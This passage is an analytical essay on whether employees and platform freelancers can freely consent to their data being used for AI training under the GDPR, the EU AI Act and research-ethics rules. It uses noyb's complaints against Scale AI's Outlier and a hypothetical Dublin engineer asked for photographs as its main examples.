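The complaints that noyb filed in October 2026 test Scale AI's claim that its workers agreed. These workers are freelancers who write prompts and rank chatbots' answers on its Outlier platform. Rijo (2026), in *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers*, reports that noyb acts for an individual worker in each complaint. It filed two in Austria and one each in France, Italy and the Netherlands. Scale AI has no main establishment in the EU, so no single regulator takes the lead, and the four authorities could reach different conclusions.

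The first of the workers' three grievances is tracking. The French complaint alleges that a tool called Fullstory logged cursor movements and keyboard input and contacted its servers every few seconds, according to EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance* (2026) cites a Reuters report that researchers found the resulting file could be turned into a video replaying a whole work session. Other trackers came from companies such as LinkedIn and Google.

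The workers also object to repeatedly having to send identity documents and videos of their faces to Persona, a verification company, without being told why. Four of them asked Outlier for copies of their data between December 2025 and May 2026 and say they never got an answer.

Scale AI called the allegations "unfounded and inaccurate". It told Reuters that it discloses its practices and requires consent, and that it uses its tools to verify identities, prevent fraud, protect clients' confidential information and pay people accurately. It added that contributors switch on its separate screen-recording tool themselves.

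Scale AI's notice about that tool, dated August 2026, complicates this reply. Popular AI found that in it the company expressly does not rely on GDPR consent for screen monitoring. It relies on its legitimate interests, another of the six legal bases. A freelancer who clicks to share her screen gives her browser permission to capture it, but Scale AI does not treat the click as legal consent. The company can therefore truthfully say that she agreed, in the everyday sense, without having to show that she agreed freely.

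The tool captures the screen about once a minute on monitored projects, and the screenshots may include private messages or other open tabs. A freelancer who refuses can't start paid sessions on those projects, but she can stay on the platform and take unmonitored work. If there were plenty of that work at the same pay, it would serve much the same purpose as the equivalent desks in the film crew example. Thomas Le Bonniec, a sociologist who spent two years studying Outlier, doubts that its workers have that much choice. "You work when the platform wants you to and there are tasks available," he told Reuters.

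Scale AI does appeal to consent for the other practices, but its reply covers only part of the test. Telling people about a practice helps to make their consent informed, and getting them to click a button may make it unambiguous, but neither makes it free. In *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026), noyb complains that workers have to go through the identity checks to earn money. Scale AI can reasonably answer that a platform paying strangers over the internet needs some kind of identity check, but this is a much less convincing reason for LinkedIn to receive information about someone's working session.

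The guidance on employment may still apply to the workers even if they are called freelancers. The Article 29 Working Party meant its opinion to cover every employment relationship, with or without an employment contract, and specifically mentioned freelance work. Whether Outlier's contributors are in such a relationship is disputed.

### Twenty photographs, element by element

The manager's request in Dublin does well on some parts of the test. Niamh chose and uploaded twenty pictures, which is an unambiguous action. Her employment contract doesn't mention the photographs, so the company hasn't tied the contract to them. The manager also made the request separately from any other paperwork.

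Whether her consent was specific depends on the wording of the form. She can understand and judge a purpose like "to test our new image model", but not "to improve our products", because that could cover training a different model next year or putting her face in an advertisement. If the company also wants to ask the team how they feel about the generated pictures of themselves, it should get separate consent for that.

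Niamh's consent is informed only if she knows that her employer will hold the pictures, what it will do with them and that she can withdraw. If an outside company runs the tests, she should know that too. She can't learn any of this from the single word "voluntary". If her employer also planned to run the pictures through facial recognition software, they could become biometric data, which the GDPR protects more strictly. It would then probably need her explicit consent, which means an express statement, not just an upload.

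The request probably fails the requirement that consent be freely given. Niamh's manager could see who had uploaded, and eventually she was the only one who hadn't. She couldn't know whether refusing would count against her, and nobody had told her that it wouldn't. Under the Board's approach, she doesn't have to prove that it would have. Her fear of the consequences counts, and the company created the conditions for that fear.

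The company would also struggle to prove that Niamh consented freely. Its record of her upload shows that she agreed, but not that she could have refused. The best evidence would be employees who refused and were treated no worse for it. For example, a company could point to three engineers who declined last year, two of whom have since been promoted. Niamh's employer has no such examples because all eight members of her team supplied photographs.

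The company could fix much of this cheaply. Someone outside the team's management could collect the pictures and keep the names from the manager, and the message could explain that the company will buy licensed photographs if too few people volunteer. Some pressure would remain. In the phone experiment by Sommers and Bohns, telling students that they could safely refuse made no significant difference to how many complied. Keeping the names from the manager is more likely to work because it changes the situation itself.

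### Taking the data back

Suppose Niamh regrets uploading her pictures. Withdrawing consent has to be as easy as giving it, so if she uploaded them with a few clicks, the company can't make her write to the legal department to remove them. It also must not treat her worse for withdrawing. Protecting her may be harder than protecting someone who refused at the start, because withdrawing draws attention. Her manager may have forgotten who uploaded late, but will probably notice a request to remove pictures.

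Her photographs are in a test set, so someone can simply delete the twenty files and run the next test without them. Earlier scores that included her pictures can stand, because under Article 7(3) of the GDPR, withdrawing consent does not make earlier processing unlawful.

It would be much harder if the company had trained the model on them. Training involves showing a model many examples and slightly adjusting its parameters, often billions of numbers, each time. Niamh's twenty pictures, along with millions of others, would have changed many of these numbers slightly. The company could delete her files from the training set, but it could not identify any part of the model as hers.

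The surest way to remove her influence is to retrain the model without her pictures, which may cost millions for a large model. A company that plans ahead can train separate parts of a system on separate slices of the data and retrain only the part trained on her pictures, though this may make the system worse. Other methods adjust a finished model to behave as if it had never been trained on particular examples. These are cheaper, but it is hard to check that they have worked completely.

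Under Article 7(3) of the GDPR, any training that took place before Niamh withdrew her consent remains lawful, as long as that consent was valid. The company must stop using her photographs, and it must erase them unless it has another legal basis for keeping them. Whether it must also change the model depends largely on whether the model still contains personal data about her. She has a strong argument that it does if a user could get it to produce a recognisable picture of her. Otherwise, the company can argue that the model contains none of her personal data.

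If her consent was never free, however, the company never had valid consent, and Article 7(3) doesn't protect the training. In December 2024 the European regulators issued guidance on AI models. Fortune's *Europe's privacy watchdogs tell AI companies what they must do* (2024) reported that companies may struggle to comply if they trained their models on illegally collected data and don't prevent users from accessing it. If an employer trains a model on its staff's photographs with only their consent to rely on, and a regulator later decides that the staff had no genuine choice, the employer risks a fine and may also have trouble using the model lawfully.

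The EDPB describes consent as a reversible decision, so if the company can't realistically remove an employee's pictures from a trained model, it should tell her before she uploads them. It could also wait a month before training so that people who change their minds can get their photographs back. Neither step makes the decision fully reversible, but an employee who knows the deadline for withdrawing her photographs can at least decide whether to do so in time.

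### Is the rule paternalistic?

A well-paid engineer might find this doubt insulting. She has read the form, likes the project and wants the model to work on faces like hers. The law lets her take out a mortgage, agree to an operation and sign the employment contract itself, so she might ask why regulators should doubt her consent to supplying twenty photographs just because she has a boss.

The Board's guidance doesn't distinguish between an engineer with three job offers and a cleaner who could lose his home if he lost his job, though on Olsaretti's account that difference could decide whether they agreed voluntarily. It supports its claim that employees are unlikely to respond freely by citing earlier opinions from the same regulators, without any evidence about how employees behave. And if "no adverse consequences at all" is taken literally, hardly any request could pass, since even in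 the film-crew example the employees who refuse to be filmed have to move desks.

But the engineer can still upload her photographs. The rule limits what her employer may conclude from her doing so. The employer can still rely on her consent if it makes refusing safe, which takes nothing away from her and also protects her colleague, who received the same message and dreaded it. The company can't easily tell from their uploads which of them was willing, so it makes sense to put the burden on the company, which designed the request and can change it.

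The phone experiments provide some of the support that the regulators' guidance lacks. They give good reason not to take an employer's word that its staff felt free, but weaker reason to think that any particular employee didn't. The presumption is easier to defend as a rule about the burden of proof than as a description of how most employees feel.

The charge of paternalism has more force because a rule meant to protect the engineer from pressure to consent could take the decision away from her. A company that gives up on consent may decide not to collect the data, but it may also choose another legal basis, as Scale AI did for its screen monitoring. It then doesn't need her agreement, though she may have a right to object.

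## What else can an employer in Europe rely on?

Niamh's employer can't make its use of the twenty photographs lawful by choosing a new legal basis now, because the EDPB's guidelines on consent do not allow a company to switch to another basis once the consent it relied on turns out to be invalid. But before the employer approaches the next team, it could remove the word "voluntary" from the form and choose one of the five other bases in Article 6 of the GDPR.

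Three of the GDPR's five alternatives to consent rarely help. The law requires an employer to report pay to the tax office but not to test an image model, nobody's life depends on the test, and a private company seldom performs a public task. That leaves the employment contract and the company's legitimate interests.

### What the contract requires

A company may process personal data when this is necessary to perform a contract with the person concerned. The Article 29 Working Party gave paying staff as its example. In a 2023 case between Meta and the German competition authority, the EU's Court of Justice held that the processing must be objectively indispensable to something integral to the contract. Being useful or mentioned in the contract isn't enough. The case concerned Facebook's users, but the same provision covers employment contracts.

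Using employees' data to train or test a product will rarely be necessary for their employment contracts, because employees like Niamh can do their jobs without supplying it. Adding a clause about AI training to their contracts would not change that.

It would be different for a voice actor hired to record ten hours of speech for a synthetic voice, because the company is paying for the recordings. The engineer was hired to fix code, and she can fix it just as well if nobody logs her clicks. That weakens any argument that her clicks are also part of the work the company pays for.

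### Legitimate interests, in three steps

Most employers will therefore turn to legitimate interests. The EDPB (2024) explained in Opinion 28/2024 how this basis applies to AI models. A company must pass three tests and document its reasoning.

The employer first needs a legitimate purpose, which must be lawful, clearly stated and real, not speculative. The EDPB accepts that developing a chatbot can qualify. Collecting material that might be useful for future products probably wouldn't, but a company that knows what it is building should have little trouble meeting this requirement.

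The processing must also be necessary for that purpose. If a less intrusive method would work just as well, the company has to use it, and if it could build the model without personal data, it doesn't need the data. The Dublin request looks weak on this point, because the company could buy licensed photographs instead. Records of office work are harder to replace, but a company that needs examples of people using spreadsheets could record a few paid volunteers for a week instead of all its staff for a year.

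Finally, the company weighs its interest against those of the people whose data it wants. The EDPB mentions their interest in keeping control of their data, and warns that indiscriminate collection can make people feel watched and censor themselves. That warning was about companies that gather data from the public internet, but the worry seems stronger at work. An engineer who knows that her chats will train a model may stop asking colleagues whether the product is safe. The Article 29 Working Party warned in 2017 that monitoring could deter staff from organising or reporting wrongdoing. It considered limits essential to a fair balance, such as excluding personal messages and sampling instead of recording continuously.

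France's data protection authority, the CNIL, published guidance on legitimate interests and AI in June 2025. The CNIL accepts legitimate interests as a legal basis for much AI development. The safeguards it suggests include a delay between collecting data and training on them, and a chance to opt out in advance without giving a reason. Both would help employees a good deal, but a company doesn't have to offer them if it passes the balancing test in some other way.

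### The right to object

Someone whose data a company uses on this basis can object under Article 21 of the GDPR. The company must then stop unless it demonstrates compelling grounds that override her interests.

The right to object is weaker than the right to withdraw consent, which an employee can use without giving a reason and the company can't refuse. An objection has to rest on the person's "particular situation". If a former partner has stalked Niamh, she has a strong case for keeping her face out of a test set, but she would have to tell her employer about him. If she just dislikes the idea, she may not have a case.

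ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* argues that the right becomes largely theoretical once a company has trained a model. Withdrawing consent has the same problem. The EDPB's Opinion 28/2024 gives employees some help. Under it, a company can call a model anonymous only if the chance of obtaining personal data about people in the training set, whether by extraction or through ordinary questions, is insignificant. A model adjusted to mimic a particular employee's voice can't meet that standard, so she keeps her rights over it.

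However, if the company can show that its finished model is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to running it, even if the training was unlawful. A regulator could still punish the company for the training, but the employee would have little basis for objecting to the model's use.

### Messages written for another purpose

The company has to ask Niamh for photographs, but it already has her messages. She wrote them to get work done, and the company kept them so that the work could continue. Training a model is a new purpose, and the GDPR prohibits companies from reusing data in a way that is incompatible with the purpose for which they collected them. Unless the person consents or a specific law permits the reuse, the company must consider at least five things under Article 6(4):

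- how closely the old and new purposes are linked;
- the context in which it collected the data, especially its relationship with the people concerned;
- the nature of the data, especially whether they are special category data;
- the possible consequences for those people;
- safeguards, such as encryption or replacing names with codes.

Suppose an engineer reports in a bug tracker that the login page has failed, and a colleague explains how to fix it. The company wants to use such entries to train an internal assistant that suggests repairs. This reuse is probably compatible with the original purpose, because the two purposes are close, the text contains little about either person, the company can remove their names, and the engineers would hardly be surprised.

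Suppose the company wants to train an office agent for sale, using five years of everyone's private messages. In those messages, one employee asked for a day off after a miscarriage, and another complained about his manager. Each was writing to one trusted colleague, and the product might replace them both. The company would find this very hard to defend, even if it removed the names. The Article 29 Working Party objected to something similar when it listed, among illegitimate uses of workplace data, installing a system to protect property and then using it to monitor employees' performance.

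An employer can avoid the compatibility question for future messages by telling staff about the training before they write them, because training is then one of the original purposes. The EDPB expects a company to give some detail about such a purpose, including the type of model, what it should be able to do and whether the company intends to sell it. The announcement doesn't cover messages written before it, or messages from people who weren't told. For example, screenshots of an American employee's computer, like those Meta took, can include a message written by a colleague in Dublin who never received the announcement.

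### Faces, voices and the gap in Article 9

To use special category data, an employer needs both an Article 6 basis, such as legitimate interests, and one of the ten exceptions to the ban in Article 9 of the GDPR. These data include information about health, ethnic origin, religion, sexual orientation and trade union membership. The exception for employment law covers matters such as sick pay, and others cover medical care, legal claims and some scientific research. For ordinary product development, explicit consent is often the only exception that fits, and employees can rarely give it freely.

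This makes office messages riskier to use than they look. In the 2023 Meta case, the Court held that when a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them, the prohibition covers the whole set even if only one item is sensitive. An employer that wants to train on chats therefore has to remove sensitive messages first, such as one mentioning a miscarriage. These are hard to find because people rarely label them.

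Photographs and voice recordings become special category data mainly when a company uses them as biometric data to identify someone. The GDPR defines biometric data as the result of "specific technical processing" of a person's physical or behavioural characteristics that allows or confirms unique identification. Under Recital 51, a photograph is not biometric data merely because it shows a face. Niamh's pictures are ordinary personal data if her employer uses them to check whether an image model draws ears properly, but Article 9 applies if her employer's software turns measurements of her face into a template for recognising her.

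A voice recording is likewise ordinary data when it's used to test whether a model can transcribe an Irish accent, but becomes biometric data when it's turned into a voiceprint that unlocks the speaker's account. Voice cloning is harder to classify. The model reproduces what makes an employee's voice recognisable, but the company isn't using it to identify her, so Article 9 may not apply, even though she might mind being cloned more than having a voiceprint taken.

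A photograph can also fall under Article 9 because of what it reveals. Suppose the company picks out the Black engineer on Niamh's team so that it can test its model on dark skin. It is then using her pictures as information about her ethnic origin, even if no software identifies her.

A new provision may let it do this without her consent. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in the Official Journal of the European Union, added Article 4a in July 2026 to the EU's AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to their risks. The regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, allows companies in exceptional cases to use special category data to detect and correct harmful or discriminatory bias. The use must be strictly necessary, and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, must be inadequate for the purpose. Companies must also restrict access to the data, keep the data from other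 parties and delete the data once they have corrected the bias.

Niamh's employer would still need an Article 6 basis and would have to explain why synthetic faces were inadequate. If it succeeded, the consent requirement would no longer protect the engineer whose pictures mattered most. The employer would have a good reason to use them, since biased models harm people who look like her, but she might fairly ask why she should supply the pictures to fix those models.

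### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act has its own consent rule for tests. Articles 60 and 61 allow companies to test high-risk AI systems in real-world conditions before release, but participants must first give informed consent, except in law enforcement tests. The company must tell them the test's aims and duration, any inconvenience involved, and their right to refuse or leave without detriment. Participants can demand that their data be deleted, and the company must be able to reverse or disregard the system's predictions.

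Employees will sometimes be the people taking part. Tools that help decide on promotions are on the Act's high-risk list. If Niamh's employer built one and tried it on its own engineers, it would need freely given consent from people whose promotions were at stake. Article 60 gives special protection to people who are vulnerable because of age or disability, but none to people who work for the tester. The company would also need a GDPR basis for using personal data, because consent to the test doesn't cover that use.

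Much of the testing that AI companies ask of staff falls outside these articles. The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a product reaches the market (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), except for real-world testing. A coding assistant or a general chatbot usually isn't high-risk, so an engineer who tries one at her desk gets no consent rights from Article 61.

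The Digital Omnibus on AI did not change the consent rules, but it extended real-world testing to AI in certain regulated products. The extension has applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*. The Omnibus also postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for systems such as the promotion tool. Until then, a company may have little reason to use the testing procedure, because it can put the tool into service without meeting the requirements the procedure is meant to prepare it for.

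Some practices are illegal whatever employees agree to. Since February 2025 the Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. An employer can't use software that infers boredom from its engineers' faces in meetings, even if they all consent. The European Commission's guidelines limit the ban to inferences from biometric data such as faces and voices, so it doesn't cover software that infers someone's mood from her written messages. For this purpose the Act defines biometric data more broadly than the GDPR does, and the ban applies even if the software can't identify anyone.

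The AI Act's ban on inferring employees' emotions doesn't seem to cover collecting training data. A company that films its staff to teach a model about facial expressions is not yet inferring their emotions, and the Act exempts development work. Employees would have to rely on the GDPR for protection. But if the company then tested the finished system on them in real working conditions, the ban would apply, because Article 60 doesn't permit tests of prohibited practices.

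### The proposal to change the GDPR

The GDPR may soon change. The Commission proposed a second Digital Omnibus, covering data protection, in November 2025, but it is not yet law. Its Article 88c would state expressly that companies may rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI.

Member states opposed the Commission's proposed provision in April 2026, when Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* treated the matter as finished. In September, IVSZ's *Joint Industry Letter Digital Omnibus* (2026) called the provision's removal one of the most consequential departures from the Commission's plan. The letter asked for it to be restored, arguing that a mention in the recitals would not give businesses enough certainty. On 21 October the Council, which represents the member states, agreed on a negotiating position that restored the provision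 as Article 88bis. The European Parliament probably won't settle its position until February 2027, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), and negotiations must wait for it, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

People disagree about how much this would change. In *AI* (2026), noyb calls it a "digital expropriation" and argues that AI companies' profits would typically override people's rights. KIberblick reports that the balancing test would stay because the new article refers to the existing provision on legitimate interests, which contains it. That reading of the wording seems right, but noyb has a point about the effect, because a regulator weighing an employee's objections against a use of data that the law expressly approves may well give the company more benefit of the doubt.

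The right to object matters more for employees. The Commission's draft included an unconditional right, which would have let Niamh refuse without mentioning the stalker. The Council's version refers to the ordinary right under Article 21, which, as noyb points out, people would have anyway.

The Council would also create a narrow exception for special category data in AI training. A note from its presidency limits it to "incidental and residual" processing, where a company did not set out to use such data. The exception would help an employer that missed the message about the miscarriage when filtering its chats. If the employer found the message later, it would have to delete it or, if that was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's output. An employer that deliberately collected voiceprints could not use the exception.

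### Does an employee gain or lose when consent goes?

An employee who would have said yes to anything is clearly better off if her employer relies on legitimate interests instead of consent. Consent leaves most of the work to Niamh, who has to read the form, judge the risk and say no to her manager. If her employer relies on legitimate interests, it has to justify the request, look for less intrusive methods and stop if it can't find a good enough reason. Even with eight signatures, it owes this to everyone whose data it wants, including people too nervous to complain.

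The employer carries out the assessment itself, and a regulator may never read it unless somebody complains. An employee who complains or objects stands out more than one who ignores a consent form. Her objection may also fail, because the company can go ahead anyway if its reasons are strong enough.

How much Niamh loses depends on what data the company wants. A legal basis permits the company to use data, but doesn't oblige her to take twenty photographs of herself. Employment law determines whether her manager can order her to, and in practice she could still just not upload them. But the company collects her messages and keystrokes without needing her cooperation. If it relies on something other than consent to use these, she loses her veto unless it offers her an opt-out.

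An employer can rely on legitimate interests instead of consent, do the assessment this requires, and still let anyone opt out for any reason before training begins. Opting out would carry some of the same social pressure as refusing consent, so the list of names should go to someone outside the team. But the company could no longer treat silence or a click as proof that the whole project was fair. This seems better than either consent or legitimate interests alone, and a company that refuses to offer an opt-out for chats and screen recordings should have to explain why it needs data from unwilling employees in particular.

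An opt-out would protect an employee's data, but not necessarily her job. In *Meta's Worker Surveillance Tests EU Rules on AI and Labor* (Carolan, 2026), Li Andersson, a Finnish member of the European Parliament who chairs its employment committee, called privacy a "woefully insufficient" basis for regulating such projects. She thought Meta was less interested in how any individual behaved than in pooling its workers' labour to train its systems. If an agent trained on a thousand engineers' work can replace them, an engineer who opted out may lose her job along with the rest.

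## What do research ethics rules require when participants work for the investigator?

Doctors were recruiting their own nurses and students for studies, and armies were recruiting soldiers, long before companies wanted employees' data for AI. Ethics committees have therefore had decades to think about subordinate participants, who are people studied by or for someone with authority over their job, pay or career. Under European data protection law, the main question is whether Niamh's consent to the use of her face for an image model was good enough. Research ethics rules deal with more practical questions: who may ask her, who may be present and who finds out her answer.

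### Authority, dependence and easy availability

The American rules grew out of *The Belmont Report*, which a national commission wrote in 1979 and the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) still publishes. The commission cited abuses including the Tuskegee study, in which researchers left poor Black men with syphilis untreated long after an effective treatment became available.

The commission defined coercion and undue influence, which the later regulations do not. Coercion is an overt threat of harm, made intentionally to get someone to comply. Undue influence works through an excessive or improper reward "or other overture". The commission thought that unjustifiable pressure usually comes from people in authority who urge a course of action, especially if they could punish a refusal. It also admitted that nobody can say precisely where persuasion ends and undue influence begins.

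One of the commission's examples of undue influence, a threat to withdraw health services from someone entitled to them, seems to be coercion by its own definition. The definitions also don't settle Niamh's case, because the single message she received was fairly mild urging but came from someone with authority over her.

The commission's guidance on choosing participants is more awkward for AI companies. It wanted researchers to check whether they were picking a group for its "easy availability" rather than for reasons related to the problem they were studying. It was worried about welfare patients and prisoners, who are in a much worse position than a well-paid engineer, but staff are easily available too. A company that records office workers to teach an agent office work can at least say that it needs office workers. The Dublin team was nearby, but their faces have no special connection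 with the image model.

The Common Rule, a set of regulations shared by many US federal agencies, turned these principles into procedures. Under the current wording, in HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), an institutional review board must approve most studies before they begin. The board has at least five members, including one with no other tie to the institution and one who isn't a scientist. Studies need additional safeguards if participants are likely to be vulnerable to coercion or undue influence, such as children, prisoners, people with impaired decision-making, and people at an economic or educational disadvantage. The list doesn't mention employees, but it begins with "such as", so a board can treat them as vulnerable too. The board can also send someone to watch researchers ask for consent.

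The World Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki* (1964, last revised in October 2024) requires a qualified person to ask for consent in the researcher's place if a potential participant depends on the researcher. That person must be independent of the relationship. Participants must be able to refuse or leave "without reprisal". Researchers should include people in situations of particular vulnerability only if the study can't be done with a less vulnerable group, or if excluding them would worsen the disparities they face.

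By that last standard, the company should not have involved Niamh, because strangers' photographs would have worked as well. The Black engineer on her team is a harder case, because a model that nobody tests on dark skin will probably work worse for people with dark skin, including her. That is a reason to include dark-skinned people in the test set, but the company can find them outside the team.

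In its 2016 guidelines, the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS) treats hierarchy itself as a source of vulnerability. Its examples include medical students, junior hospital and laboratory staff, and soldiers, who may hope for favours if they join or fear retaliation if they don't. The international standard for clinical trials has a similar test, reproduced in the University of North Carolina's glossary entry *Vulnerable populations*. A person is vulnerable if the expectation of benefits or retaliation, "whether justified or not", may unduly influence her. So Niamh's worry about her promotion would count even if her manager would never have let a refusal affect it.

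### Keeping superiors out of the room

Soldiers are trained to do what their superiors want, so it is especially hard for the military to ensure that they volunteer freely for research. The US Defense Department's Instruction 3216.02 is the most detailed attempt to address this problem. Michigan State University's *MSU HRPP Manual Section 2-2-A* describes the version in force since July 2025, which covers the department's civilian staff and contractors as well as soldiers.

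Military and civilian superiors may not influence a subordinate's decision about joining a study. They also may not be present when researchers recruit their subordinates or ask for their consent. A sergeant can't sit at the back of the hall while a researcher tells her platoon about a study, even if she stays silent. If she wants to take part herself, she can go to a separate session.

This rule also means the Defense Department needs to know only whether the sergeant was in the hall. It doesn't have to prove what the sergeant intended, a question that matters in Appelbaum and colleagues' account.

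If a study carries more than minimal risk and researchers recruit for it at a group briefing, the review board must appoint an ombudsperson who is not on the research team and has no conflict of interest. The ombudsperson attends the briefing to check that the researchers explain that joining is voluntary and that what they tell people matches the script the board approved. Anyone with doubts should also be able to talk to the ombudsperson.

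Minimal risk means roughly no more risk than daily life or a routine medical examination. The dangers of a soldier's job don't count as daily life, so a researcher can't call a study minimal risk just because soldiers face worse at work.

The department also prohibits extra pay for taking part while on duty, with a few exceptions. The consent form must mention any risk of losing a security clearance or other credentials. If the study could affect participants' fitness for duty, the form must also advise them to consult their command before enrolling. But a soldier who follows this advice reveals to her superiors that she is thinking of volunteering, and they may notice if she then doesn't.

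Civilian employers have milder versions. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, generally lets its staff join its own studies. Under the policy that NIH (2020) adopted for them, investigators may not approach subordinates directly, either in person or by individual email, although they can put up flyers where public notices are permitted. Further rules apply when someone wants to join a study that her own unit or supervisor is running:

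- The investigator must tell her that neither joining nor refusing will affect her job, for better or worse.
- Someone who doesn't supervise her should take her consent, if possible.
- A third party must watch.

Unlike the Defense Department, NIH requires an observer even for harmless studies in which participants work for the investigator. But NIH's observer may be less independent. NIH prefers a bioethics consultant or another outsider, then an investigator on the same study from a different unit. If neither is available, any qualified investigator on the study may observe. NIH also lets the supervisor obtain consent if nobody else can, which the Defense Department forbids.

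A 2020 NIH information sheet can help staff spot the problem themselves by prompting them to ask whether the person seeking their consent is their supervisor, co-worker or subordinate. In March 2025, NIH also addressed family relationships, barring researchers from taking consent from their own relatives, according to its *Policy Updates*.

The promise that joining a study won't help an employee is at least as important as the promise that refusing won't hurt, but a manager can favor participants without noticing. A more reliable safeguard is to collect data in a way that keeps supervisors from knowing who is taking part, which the University of Virginia's guidance on workplace studies recommends as a general rule.

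Northeastern University's *Research involving employees* (2025) warns investigators that coercion need not be intentional, or even explicitly "felt". An employee may think that joining would improve her next appraisal or help her get a flexible schedule. This is nearly the opposite of the Belmont definition, and it stretches "coercion" a long way, to cover cases where nobody makes or feels a threat. The warning is better as advice than as a definition, because the investigator can't see what the employee expects but can arrange the study so that joining couldn't affect her appraisal.

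None of these documents gives figures on how many subordinates feel pressured to join. The rules are based on a history of abuse and on plausible reasoning about authority. The phone experiments by Sommers and Bohns, and the case of the man who joined a trial partly to please his boss, give some reason to expect such pressure, but they can't show how common it is among employees. An employer that finds these safeguards excessive could survey its staff anonymously to learn how many feel pressured.

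### Should staff be able to take part at all?

Few people who have written about the question want to ban employees from their employer's studies, though a ban would be the surest way to protect them from pressure. Rose and Pietri called workers a vulnerable population in the title of their 2002 article on workers as research subjects. In *Employees as Research Participants* (2016), David Resnik agrees that employees are vulnerable, but warns that a blanket ban could harm their welfare and restrict their freedom. Resnik would let them take part, with restrictions.

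WCG's *Employees as Research Participants*, a page of advice from a commercial ethics-review firm, summarises what Resnik would require. The direct supervisor should have no part in recruiting participants, taking their consent or running the study. Researchers should replace names with codes, or at least keep the supervisor from seeing whose data are whose. They could also hold private sessions away from the workplace or outside working hours. WCG adds that co-workers on a study may also learn things about a participant that they would otherwise never know.

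The case for letting staff join their employer's studies is strongest in medicine. A nurse with a serious illness may want the experimental drug her hospital is testing, and a ban meant to protect her from her boss would deny her a possible treatment. An engineer loses much less if her employer won't use photographs of her. She may want to help the model work on faces like hers, but she can usually do that in other ways, such as reporting its mistakes. The medical argument therefore gives little support to an AI company that asks staff for data that benefit only the company.

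Excluding staff can also spoil a study. A study of how nurses catch infections at work needs nurses, and a company studying how its engineers use a coding tool needs those engineers. But relying on staff can bias a test set of faces. Eight colleagues from one Dublin office are a poor sample of the people who will use the model, so the company would get better results from a wider group even if all eight were happy to take part. People who feel pressured may also supply poor data, such as photos of themselves in sunglasses.

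When staff join the studies they work on, enthusiasm may be a more common problem than pressure. *Ethical Considerations for Enrolling “Invested Parties” in Large-Scale Clinical Studies* draws on RECOVER, a large American research programme on long COVID. It accepts that staff may feel compelled to take part, for example when their site is short of participants, but considers it more likely that they will be unusually keen because they care about the disease and already know the research. It suggests having an independent support person judge whether junior staff have decided voluntarily, and using a consent process that draws everyone's attention to risks such as loss of privacy.

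Many people at AI companies are probably like these keen researchers. An engineer who believes in the image model may quickly upload her photographs without asking who will see them. Because nobody has pressured her, promising that she can safely refuse doesn't help her. She needs someone to tell her plainly what could go wrong.

The University of Utah has a sensible compromise based on risk. Any employee can join a minimal-risk study. For riskier studies, the university bars people whose supervisor is an investigator on the study or reports to one. Uploading pictures for a private test set would probably count as minimal risk, so Niamh could have taken part. A voice clone that callers couldn't tell from the real employee would be harder to classify as minimal risk.

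### Why AI companies can usually ignore all this

The Common Rule applies to research that a US federal agency conducts, supports or regulates, so it doesn't normally cover a company that tests its own model with its own money. But the Food and Drug Administration has similar rules for trials of medical products, which could cover an AI diagnostic tool. The Defense Department's instruction applies to research the department supports, whether with money, equipment or access to personnel. If it paid an AI company to study how soldiers use a chatbot, the company would have to keep the soldiers' superiors out of the recruitment sessions. But selling the Pentagon a finished chatbot wouldn't bring the company's tests on its own engineers under these rules. The U.S. Air Force's version of the instruction, *Protection of Human Subjects and Adherence to Ethical Standards* (2024), includes a new section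 on artificial intelligence.

Even with federal funding, much of what AI companies do with their staff would not count as research under the Common Rule, which defines research as a systematic investigation designed to develop or contribute to "generalizable knowledge". The rule has no exclusion for product testing, and its definition of research expressly includes testing and evaluation. But ordinary product tests fall outside the definition because they are meant to teach a company about one product, such as whether its image model draws ears properly. The rule also protects only people about whom an investigator obtains information, so it would not cover an engineer who only reports bugs in the software.

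The line between research and product testing makes sense for deciding which projects need a committee's approval, but it is a poor guide to which employees need protection from their bosses. If Niamh's employer used her pictures to write a paper on why image models in general handle some faces badly, the project would look much more like research, although the pictures, the manager and the pressure on Niamh would be the same.

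The Defense Department explicitly draws a similar line. Its instruction doesn't count operational test and evaluation as research on people, so soldiers who try out new equipment under field conditions get no ombudsperson. It also excludes network monitoring done only to check compliance and surveys done only to tell officials how a programme is performing. An AI company could fairly point out that even the department with the most elaborate safeguards doesn't apply them to everyday testing.

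Surveys and interviews face little review even when they count as research. Anthropic's study of its own engineers, for instance, led to published findings about how AI changes work, which comes close to meeting the definition of research. Even if a federal agency had funded it, the study could have avoided full review by recording answers so that nobody could readily identify the participants. The exemption does not exclude studies run by the participants' employer.

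The American rules don't apply in Dublin unless a US agency is involved, and the Declaration of Helsinki sets out ethical principles for medical research. Niamh's employer must still obey the GDPR, but the research codes don't require it to hide her name from her manager.

Even when the rules don't bind a company, it seems reasonable for it to keep the safeguards for requests that go beyond the job, such as handing over personal data or being the subject of a study. The safeguards exist because one person has power over another's career, and that is true whoever funds the research. For these requests, they mostly mean some planning and the loss of a few people who didn't want to take part. But a company couldn't function if a committee had to approve every test of a new menu, and many employees agreed to do such tests when they took the job.

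### The Dublin request, redesigned

If the company could start again, it should first ask whether it needs its own staff to take part. If licensed photographs would do, it can buy them without involving employees. If the pictures need to be new because the model might have trained on published ones, an outside recruitment firm can invite members of the public along with employees from every office.

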